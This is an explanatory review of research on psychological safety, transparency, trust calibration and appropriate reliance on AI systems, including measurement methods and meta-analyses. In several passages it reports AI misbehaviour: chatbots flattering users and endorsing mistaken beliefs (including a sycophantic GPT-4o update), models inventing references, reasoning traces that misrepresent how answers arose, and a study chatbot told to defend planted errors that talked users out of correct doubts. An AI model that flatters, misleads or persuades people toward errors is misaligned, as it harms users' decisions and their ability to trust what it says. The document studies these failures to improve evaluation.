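# Psychological Safety and Transparency in AI Design: What the Evidence Says About Users' Trust

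## What psychological safety, transparency and trust mean in AI design

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer medical questions, comment on quarrels, write software or drive cars have to decide how far to rely on the results. To help them, designers and researchers commonly recommend that systems be transparent and psychologically safe. A transparent system gives users information about itself, such as how it reached an answer or how certain the answer is. A psychologically safe system, in the loosest use of the phrase, is one that people can use without fear or distress. The usual argument for both qualities is that people trust a system that is transparent and does not make them feel foolish, and because they trust it, they use it and benefit from it.

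The argument for transparent and psychologically safe AI contains two claims. The first is that such systems earn more trust, which a questionnaire can test because it concerns attitudes. The second is that the extra trust is good for users, which depends on what happens afterwards and is false whenever the system is wrong and a trusting user goes along with it. Companies have an obvious interest in the first claim. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) begins from the public's reluctance to accept self-driving cars and treats trust and perceived safety as factors that determine whether people intend to use them. Any rise in trust benefits a manufacturer facing that reluctance, but it benefits passengers only if the trust is warranted.

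### Three meanings of psychological safety

The term "psychological safety" comes from the study of work. Amy Edmondson used it in a 1999 paper on learning in teams, and Sirgabsou and colleagues quote a later definition she wrote with Zhike Lei: "people's perceptions of the consequences of taking interpersonal risks". A nurse has psychological safety on her ward if she believes she can report her own mistake without punishment or humiliation. A hospital that installs an AI system may strengthen or weaken that belief, for instance by making errors easier to trace, but the belief is about how her colleagues will react, not about the software.

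People who write about chatbots often use "psychological safety" to mean a user's sense, while typing, of being accepted and not judged. "Felt safety" is a better name for that, because the feeling can be sincere even while the conversation does harm. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) point to this gap in the subtitle of *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, where they ask why using such systems "Feels So Safe Yet Remains So Risky". Protection from psychological harm, by contrast, means designing a system so that using it doesn't cause distress, dependence or distorted beliefs, whether or not the user feels safe.

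Felt safety can be high even when protection fails. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who recounts a conflict with another person and assumes that the other acted out of malice. One chatbot agrees and recommends a direct confrontation. Another acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision with the user. If the user has misread the situation, the first chatbot has approved a bad decision, but the user very likely feels better because it took their side. They leave with a firmer false belief and a plan to act on it. The second chatbot's reply may hurt a little, so a questionnaire about how supported the user felt could easily rank the less protective chatbot higher.

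The two often go together. Someone who expects contempt will not mention that she has stopped sleeping. Economides and colleagues also count a cold reply as a failure, because a factually sound answer in the wrong tone can deepen distress or make a person less likely to seek help elsewhere.

### Psychological harm as an engineering problem

Research on automated vehicles has gone furthest in turning the idea of protection into engineering. Sirgabsou and colleagues start from the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which defines safety as freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable. Because this definition doesn't limit losses to injuries, they add loss of trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, and list stress, shock and fear under these. An analyst identifies the hazards that could cause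 these losses and sets goals to prevent them. The analyst then maps which part of the system controls what, and examines what happens if each control action is missing, excessive, badly timed or cut short.

In the worked example, a car turns into a narrow street at dawn, on a wet road. A pedestrian with a dog steps out from between parked cars, sees the car and stops. The car could slow down and steer around them, but it brakes hard, and the occupant is left in a spot with poor visibility, wondering whether the next car will run into the back. Nobody is hurt. The abrupt braking and the lack of any explanation are recorded as separate faults in the analysis, and the remedies include telling the driver what the car is doing, during the event and afterwards. Each fault gets a grade from A to D based on the severity of the psychological effect, how often the situation arises and how much control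 the person has over it. A lasting effect such as depression, in a common situation that the person can hardly control, gets a D, while a brief rise in heart rate is mostly too minor to be graded. The braking gets a C and the missing explanation a B.

*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of its method with working engineers from Route 25, a Portuguese self-driving project. The team applied the method to one component, a monitor that switches off automated driving when, for example, the car exceeds 40 km/h. The engineers had never used STAMP, and they produced 14 scenarios of psychological loss and seven safety goals, such as warning the driver before the system disengages. They rated the method highly. The researchers met with the team between rounds and revised the templates during the trial, so it is weak evidence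 that other engineers could use the method without help. Nobody measured drivers' reactions, so the trial provides no evidence about them, and the researchers describe it as a test of the method, not of psychological outcomes.

Counting loss of trust as a harm is a problem when the loss is justified. If the monitor switches off a driving system that has just broken its speed limit, a driver who then trusts the system less has learned something true about it, but the framework still counts the drop in trust as a loss. Most of the goals would help the driver whether or not the drop is justified, because they call for information about what the car can and cannot do. But one goal requires the vehicle to reassure the driver in an unexpected situation, and the grading does not cover whether the reassurance is deserved.

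For conversational systems, Economides and colleagues propose that evaluators assess "psychological competence". They mean a system's capacity to support a user's thinking, emotional interpretation and decisions in ways that suit the person and the purpose. They divide it into five domains:

- sensitivity to context
- emotional responsiveness
- social cognition, which here covers the signals that make a system seem authoritative
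- influence on behaviour
- sensitivity to age and vulnerability

Evaluators could test a system with scripted scenarios, panels of human raters or another AI model as judge, and follow users over time with psychometric questionnaires. The proposal includes no data or finished benchmark, and several of its authors run or advise companies in the field. It is useful as a way to focus evaluation on whether a conversation leaves the user better or worse able to think and decide.

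### What a system can be transparent about

Transparency covers several kinds of information, and a system can disclose one while withholding the others. The most basic is identity, which includes both the fact that the user is dealing with an AI and which AI it is. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) shows that the second part is easy to get wrong. Car makers are adding animated voice assistants, and researchers often design such assistants to appear as the car itself, although a separate system does the driving. When a passenger asks why the car braked, the assistant may only be guessing from what it can observe inside the car, as a fellow passenger might, but its answer seems to come from the system that braked. The passenger is then misled about which system is answering, despite knowing that the assistant is an AI.

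Most research on "explainable AI" studies explanations, meaning information offered as the reason for an answer, whether or not it reflects how the system produced the answer. Many language models also write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text that precedes the final answer. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI says that it doesn't show these traces to users, except perhaps in summary, because they may contain content that breaks its policies and because competitors could profit from them.

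A statement of confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong, which a fluent explanation may not. Sources let the user check the answer. A language model that answers from its training alone has no record of which texts an answer came from. Carson and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of chatbots in which between 30 and 90% of the references they generated to scientific papers contained errors, and some of the papers did not exist. A model that searches the web can link to real pages, but users have to open them to check the answer.

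Transparency also covers the developer's conduct, including what data it used, what rules it sets and what it knows about failures. Carson and colleagues say the large companies disclose selectively, and think they do so deliberately because a full list of training data could invite lawsuits. Information about the developer may matter more to users than any explanation of the algorithm. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on the residents' trust. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it and no company stood to profit.

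### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help users reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. It differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. People can have either without the other. A clerk can rely on software he barely trusts because his employer requires it, and a patient may trust a symptom checker but follow her sister's advice instead.

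Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how well the system performs.

Calibrated trust is easy to confuse with appropriate reliance. Imagine a tool that identifies skin conditions from photographs and is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user who expects it to be right about four times in five has well-calibrated trust, but if she follows all 100 answers, she still accepts 20 wrong ones. If she instead rejects 20 answers at random, she will on average discard 16 right ones and catch only four wrong ones. She can't identify the wrong answers from the tool's average accuracy. She needs something specific to the case, perhaps a warning that the photograph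 is blurred, or some knowledge of skin.

All of this assumes that a right answer exists. Economides and colleagues point out that many chatbot conversations have none, as when someone asks how to cope with grief. Researchers can still study how the advice affects the person's judgement, but they cannot score reliance as correct or incorrect in the same way.

### From information to better decisions

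Much of the case for transparency assumes that information about a system produces understanding, understanding produces calibrated trust, and calibrated trust produces better decisions. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a programme on this assumption that ran from 2017 to 2021. Atf and Lewis quote its aim, which was for explanations to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. John Lee and Katrina See had already argued in a 2004 paper, summarised by Sirgabsou and colleagues, that appropriate trust depends on how well a design conveys what the automation can do and how well the operator understands the way circumstances change that.

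Every link can fail. The information may be false. For example, Atf and Lewis cite work showing that the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes may not be the basis of its answer, in which case even a user who follows the reasoning perfectly will misunderstand how the model reached that answer. True information can also be too much to take in. Sirgabsou and colleagues list too much information, and information that comes too late, among the possible causes of psychological hazards, and Hardin notes that an in-depth explanation can raise trust while adding to the user's mental workload.

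The link from understanding to trust looks especially doubtful, because many other things affect trust. Economides and colleagues describe a rival sequence. A user encounters an output's tone and apparent certainty, and interprets the output through existing beliefs, mood and social habit. Fluency, personalisation and apparent authority then determine how much weight the user gives it. The output enters the user's reasoning, and the experience affects how readily the user defers next time. Information about the system is only one influence here and may be a small one. An explanation can itself add to the weight a user gives a response, since people tend to give more credit to one that looks effortful, whether or not the effort made it better. If this sequence is more accurate than DARPA's, an explanation could raise trust in right and wrong answers alike.

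Calibrated trust may still not improve the decision. The user of the skin tool knew its error rate but could not tell which of its answers were wrong. A person can also know that a chatbot flatters them and still return to it for the flattery.

### Transparency without trust as the goal

If the goal is for users to trust a system only as much as it deserves, a design that lowers trust in a poor system has succeeded. Atf and Lewis adopt the term "trust enforcement" for presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment" for giving people the relevant information and letting them decide. Some people who are given that information will decide against the system, so a lower score on a trust questionnaire may mean the design is working. Carson and colleagues go further and recommend that users approach generative AI with "hopeful skepticism" rather than trust.

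The distinction is hard to apply. Nobody can give a user all the relevant information about a large AI system, so someone has to select what to include, and trust enforcement consists of exactly this kind of selection. A workable test might be whether the selection includes the facts that count against the system.

Others hold that people are owed transparency regardless of how it affects their trust. Atf and Lewis use the word "explicability" for a standard of this kind, under which people affected by a system's outputs should be able to understand the results and, if necessary, challenge them. An applicant who is refused a loan on a model's recommendation has a claim to the reasons even if reading them doesn't change her trust. On this view, an experiment that finds no effect on trust is no argument against disclosure. Experiments on understanding are still relevant, because the applicant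 can't challenge reasons she can't follow.

### What developers say they aim at

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be more honest than ordinary manners require. It should not tell even white lies such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift, partly because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems grow more capable. They also want Claude to avoid sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and to avoid fostering reliance that is not in the person's interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but this may not be acceptable if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills. When a user relies on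 Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing concern that the person has other sources of support.

OpenAI's reasons for openness have less to do with trust. Its *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions among the ways to limit the damage when a model makes a mistake. OpenAI also commits to showing people the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

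Recent revisions of the *Model Spec* have added protections against psychological harm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 version added a section against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In these cases the model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing unfounded beliefs, much as the second chatbot did in the quarrel described earlier. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

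Both companies present these documents as aims. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the Model Spec is a target, not a claim that its models already meet it. Models can fall far short of these aims. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models keep to such specifications, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, although the company's own rules forbade sycophancy at the time.

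## How trust and appropriate reliance are measured

Most researchers measure trust in an AI system by asking users how much they trust it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Other researchers record what users do with the system's advice. The two methods can give opposite results for the same design, and a design scores better on some common behavioural measures if it makes users more gullible.

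### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is a set of 12 statements about automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It goes by several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements and average all 12 into a single trust score.

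The score depends on how well a system seems to work. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) gave 270 Americans a short story about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had worked either well or badly. Average trust in the medical app was 4.7 among people who read that it had worked well and 2.7 among the others. People with higher scores were also much more likely to say they would follow the system's recommendations. But they were predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary situation just after rating their trust, so the experiment can't show that the score predicts what people do with a real system. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version of the scale for studies that track trust over time, because stopping to rate 12 statements interrupts what participants are doing.

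A single trust score may combine two attitudes, trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe and rate both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The answers fitted a single scale poorly, and fitted acceptably only when the researchers scored trust and distrust separately. A nurse who finds a triage tool dependable but is suspicious of its purpose could get the same middling average as a colleague who has no opinion of it. Some of the split may come from the wording, since all the distrust statements are negative and people may answer negative statements differently whatever their subject. Even so, an average can hide a justified rise in distrust. One of the favourable statements, "I am familiar with the system", hardly measures trust, because people who know a system well may have learned not to believe it.

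According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications reword an established trust questionnaire, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Other researchers write their own questions or ask only one. Two studies that both report "higher trust" may therefore have measured different attitudes.

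Even a sound questionnaire leaves most behaviour unexplained. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Self-confidence also affects reliance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust scales, describes two questions based on the idea that people rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A tourist and a taxi driver may trust a navigation app equally, but the driver is more likely to ignore it.

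### Agreement, switching and accuracy

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of self-report. The simplest is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. It overstates reliance because it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction corrects for this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the initial gap. If someone first guesses that a house is worth £200,000, hears £300,000 from the AI and settles on £250,000, the weight of advice is 0.5.

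None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. Final accuracy does, but it doesn't show how the person reached the decision. A doctor who correctly identifies a tumour but then rules it out because of the AI's advice gets the same accuracy score as one who would have missed it without the AI.

Scores that combine responses to right and wrong advice can also be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But people were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise such a score, even if they follow it blindly. To rule this out, researchers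 have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Answering before and after the advice

They also need to know what the person would have decided alone. The usual method has two steps. A participant looks at a case and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps the answer or changes it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on this procedure:

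- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases corrected, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept a right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

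Participants' first answers also provide a baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing the final decisions with what the person and the AI would each have achieved alone, and with the best result possible from combining the information in both. Asking for an answer first makes the experiment somewhat less realistic. Outside experiments, many people ask the AI before they have formed a view, and having to commit first may make participants think harder than they normally would.

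### A worked example

Suppose a bank's staff make 100 yes-or-no decisions on loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The staff's first answers are right in 60 cases and the AI's in 80. Both are right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the staff in 12, and neither in 8. The bank tries three screen designs. Assume for simplicity that staff never change an answer that matches the AI's, so the designs' results can differ only in the 44 cases where the staff and the AI disagree.

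| Design | Staff errors corrected (of 32) | Right answers kept (of 12) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers matching the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 93 | 79 |
| B | 16 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 | 73 |
| C | 26 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 85 | 83 |
| Accept every AI answer | 32 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100 | 80 |

Design A produces the most reliance, so a bank that looked only at agreement would choose it. It raises the number of right answers from 60 to 79, but staff could have got 80 right by accepting every AI answer without reading the applications. They keep three right answers where the AI is wrong, but reject four of the AI's right answers.

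Staff using Design B are much better at resisting bad advice. They keep nine of their 12 right answers, but they also reject 16 right answers from the AI and finish with 73. Staff using Design C also keep nine but reject only six, so they do better than the AI would alone. Only Design C meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for "appropriate reliance", which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would separately.

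The bank might still have reason to prefer another design, because accuracy counts all errors equally and a lender may lose far more by making a bad loan than by turning away a good applicant. A hospital has an even stronger reason to care which errors remain. Schemmer and colleagues accept that the right levels of the two ratios depend on the task, and that ethical or legal requirements may matter as well as performance.

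Design A closely resembles a real experiment. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had 306 people judge ten loan applications each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some received only the advice, while others could also ask an assistant built on a large language model to explain it. The advice-only group agreed with the AI 74% of the time, and the group with the assistant 89%. Relative self-reliance was 0.57 in the advice-only group and 0.11 in the group with the assistant, but accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. Both groups would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. The group with the assistant did not report significantly higher trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this overreliance. The self-reliance figures are rough because the AI gave each person only about three wrong answers,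 but the gap between the groups is large.

Schemmer and colleagues also found a change in reliance without a change in trust, but in their study reliance improved. They asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlighted words and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was about 70% in both groups, and average trust was 4.4 and 4.45 out of 7. But participants were no more accurate with the AI's help than on their own, so the design did not meet the researchers' own standard for appropriate reliance.

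The choice of cases also affected the result of that experiment. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, so that they would have enough wrong advice to study. Participants therefore used a much less accurate AI than they would have in ordinary use. The ratios can still show whether one screen works better than another, but the final accuracy is a poor guide to how well people would do with the real system.

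### Three views of reliance

Researchers disagree about which cases to count when measuring appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments published since 2018 and identifies three views. Ten studies take the traditional view, in which only the AI's advice and the final decision matter. A person who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has over-relied, whatever they thought at first. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which uses Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios and so covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's advice. Two studies take the dominance view, which covers every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and sorts them by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

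The choice of view can more than double the reported rate of over-reliance. In the loan example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases, and staff using Design C end up with its wrong answer in 11 of them, so over-reliance is 55% under the traditional view. But in eight of those 11 cases, staff had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. The appropriateness view excludes these eight. Staff started with the right answer in 12 cases and gave it up in three, for a rate of 25%. The dominance view counts all 11 as harmful but separates mistakes the AI confirmed from those it caused.

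Leaving out cases where the AI confirms a person's mistake makes it easier to see what the advice changed. But the person may become surer of the mistake and stop looking for the truth. This omission matters particularly for sycophancy, because a chatbot that repeats whatever its user believes never disagrees, so none of its replies count toward the two ratios, even if they do harm.

The experiments behind these measures are also narrow. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 qualifying studies among 729 search results, partly because they excluded studies that recorded agreement, switching or accuracy without measuring whether reliance was appropriate. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers control the AI's errors, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Novices may also behave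 differently from professionals. Participants in the hotel-review experiment earned 12 cents for a right answer, whereas a loan officer who follows bad advice may be held responsible for the decision.

### Signs of over-reliance during use

All these measures depend on a final answer. A person working with a chatbot may exchange many messages before reaching one, and the answer doesn't show where the mistakes arose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in the way people work. They asked 77 people to complete three tasks with a chatbot: ranking equipment for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and instructed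 it to defend them if challenged. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste.

For the summary and trip tasks, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking task, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They then divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar sequences of actions, and checked which groups were associated with high or low over-reliance.

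When planning a trip, people who over-relied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful people did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Careful people also tended to read the task closely at the start. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then worked through the list on their own, whereas people who over-relied went back to the chatbot for each item. In the summary task, careful people made small changes at particular points, while those who over-relied moved long blocks of text.

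The remaining pattern is less obvious because it involved people who had doubts. They paused, typed and deleted text, and asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but still accepted the chatbot's answer. One participant reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". These people checked the advice with the same chatbot that had given it. If the chatbot had admitted its mistakes, their questions might have led them to the right answer.

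A system could use signs like these to prompt people to check a claim while they are still working, but the signs are not yet reliable enough to diagnose over-reliance. None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot and take the work seriously or risk losing some of their pay. Rapid copying may therefore have been a sensible way to finish on time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

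### Repeated use and personal advice

Most of this research uses one-off tasks with known right answers. In a single session, researchers can't see whether people learn where a system fails or gradually stop checking it. Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance develops over time, although people who use a chatbot every day have many chances to change how much they rely on it.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why the standard measures work poorly for chatbots. A chatbot may give arguments for two options and recommend neither, and a user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion. In a long conversation, it can influence how the user frames a problem without giving any advice to accept or refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's text remains in the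 user's final draft, and whether users open its sources or ask follow-up questions. These measures need careful interpretation, because someone who never opens a source may be careless or may already know the answer.

Reliance on personal advice is even harder to measure because such advice often has no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome, if necessary days or weeks later. By their definition, people over-rely if they use the chatbot and do not get the result they wanted, and under-rely if they fail without it but would have succeeded with its help. For personal advice, researchers could add questionnaires on mood and stress.

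However, an outcome can be a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The user in the earlier example, whose chatbot encouraged a confrontation, might get an apology from someone who had done nothing wrong, and by the user's own standard the advice would have worked. Another user might get careful advice and still lose a friend. Nobody can rerun either quarrel to see what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare the groups. This would show whether one kind of advice leaves people better off on average, but not whether any particular person was right to follow it.

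## Pooled studies of explanation and trust

Most experiments on explanations test one task on a few hundred people, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Some meta-analyses measure how strongly explanations are associated with trust. Others test whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. The association with trust is weak, and the effect on decisions is even smaller.

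### How closely explainability and trust go together

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of systems other than generative AI. Their main estimate of the correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it is 0.196, where 0 would mean no link and 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, such as how well the system seems to work, who built it and how trusting the person is. If both ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who find a system more explainable than the typical user does will also trust it more than the typical user does, compared with 50% if there were no link.

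The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.174 to 0.218. It is narrow because it draws on 90 studies, but it describes only the average correlation, and the studies' results differ a great deal. I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce, is 78%. Tau², the variance of the true correlation across settings, is 0.009, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.095. About 95% of true correlations should therefore lie within 0.19 of the average, or between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. This means explainability and trust are almost uncorrelated in some settings, while explainability accounts for some 14% of the variation in trust in others.

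A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, describes similar disagreement among 20 papers on explainability. In some, heatmaps showing which parts of an image led to the AI's answer made people trust and rely on the AI more in complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down or left their trust unchanged, and showing several kinds of explanation at once added to their mental workload. One study found that people who saw a system as more explainable also considered its engineers more capable, benevolent and honest.

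Careless reporting makes it hard to rely on Atf and Lewis's exact numbers. They call the correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another, although by their own cut-offs anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. They also give two values of Z (the estimate divided by its standard error), 17.1 in a table and 7.68 later in the text. They report the later value with a correlation of 0.194 and an interval of 0.174 to 0.210, but a Z of 7.68 would imply an interval from about 0.14 to 0.24. The figures in the table are consistent with each other, and either Z would rule out chance, so the mistake doesn't threaten the finding that some link exists.

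The selection of studies is also unclear. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, yet they list 30 studies that used interviews or observation. This would not be a contradiction if those studies also collected ratings, as some may have. Atf and Lewis looked for signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished by inspecting a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision, but they ran no statistical test. If such studies are missing, the true average is probably lower than 0.196.

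Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the correlation between explanation and trust would not show whether the trust was deserved, because people who rightly came to trust a good system and people who wrongly came to trust a bad one both raise it. The correlation also does not show whether the explanations led to the trust or the trust came first. Where the same people rated both a system's explanations and their own trust, those who already trusted the system may have rated its explanations more highly.

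### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers combine experiments that scored decisions in different ways by converting each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 7.5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

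In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine articles they could pool. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no AI (g = 0.59), but not reliably better than people who received advice without explanations (g = 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30). The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study, ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations in a new setting could do substantial harm or good.

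Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. (XAI means explainable AI.) The comparison of advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 people doing classification tasks with right and wrong answers. Explanations raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, this is about 1.4 points. Advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

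Haag's average is close to the 2022 one, but the larger sample narrowed the interval just enough to exclude zero. Haag graded each study for risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero again. The grading was somewhat lenient, because Haag rated a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance.

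The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features of a case had influenced the AI, 0.07 for those that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

An average near zero can result from two real effects that cancel out. In the loan experiment described earlier, for example, a conversational assistant led people to accept more correct advice but also more wrong advice. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, so the meta-analysis can't show how often such effects cancel out.

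### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.25 when the AI gave explanations and 0.21 when it did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give both topics less attention. Their comparison is less direct than Haag's, however, because experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in their tasks or participants.

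Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one of the pooled studies, people judged hotel reviews and pictures of birds with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People identified fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who need an AI's help more are also less able to tell whether its explanation is sound.

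*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the newest meta-analysis on generative AI. AI agents search for experiments, decide which ones qualify, extract the results and update the analysis as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. The gap found in 2024 remained with the newer models.

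In this analysis, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations from generative AI, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the gains. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these results as exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks or stronger models. The AI was usually better than people at the decision tasks, so an explanation that only made people follow the AI would also have raised their scores. The researchers report no similar link when people with AI are compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

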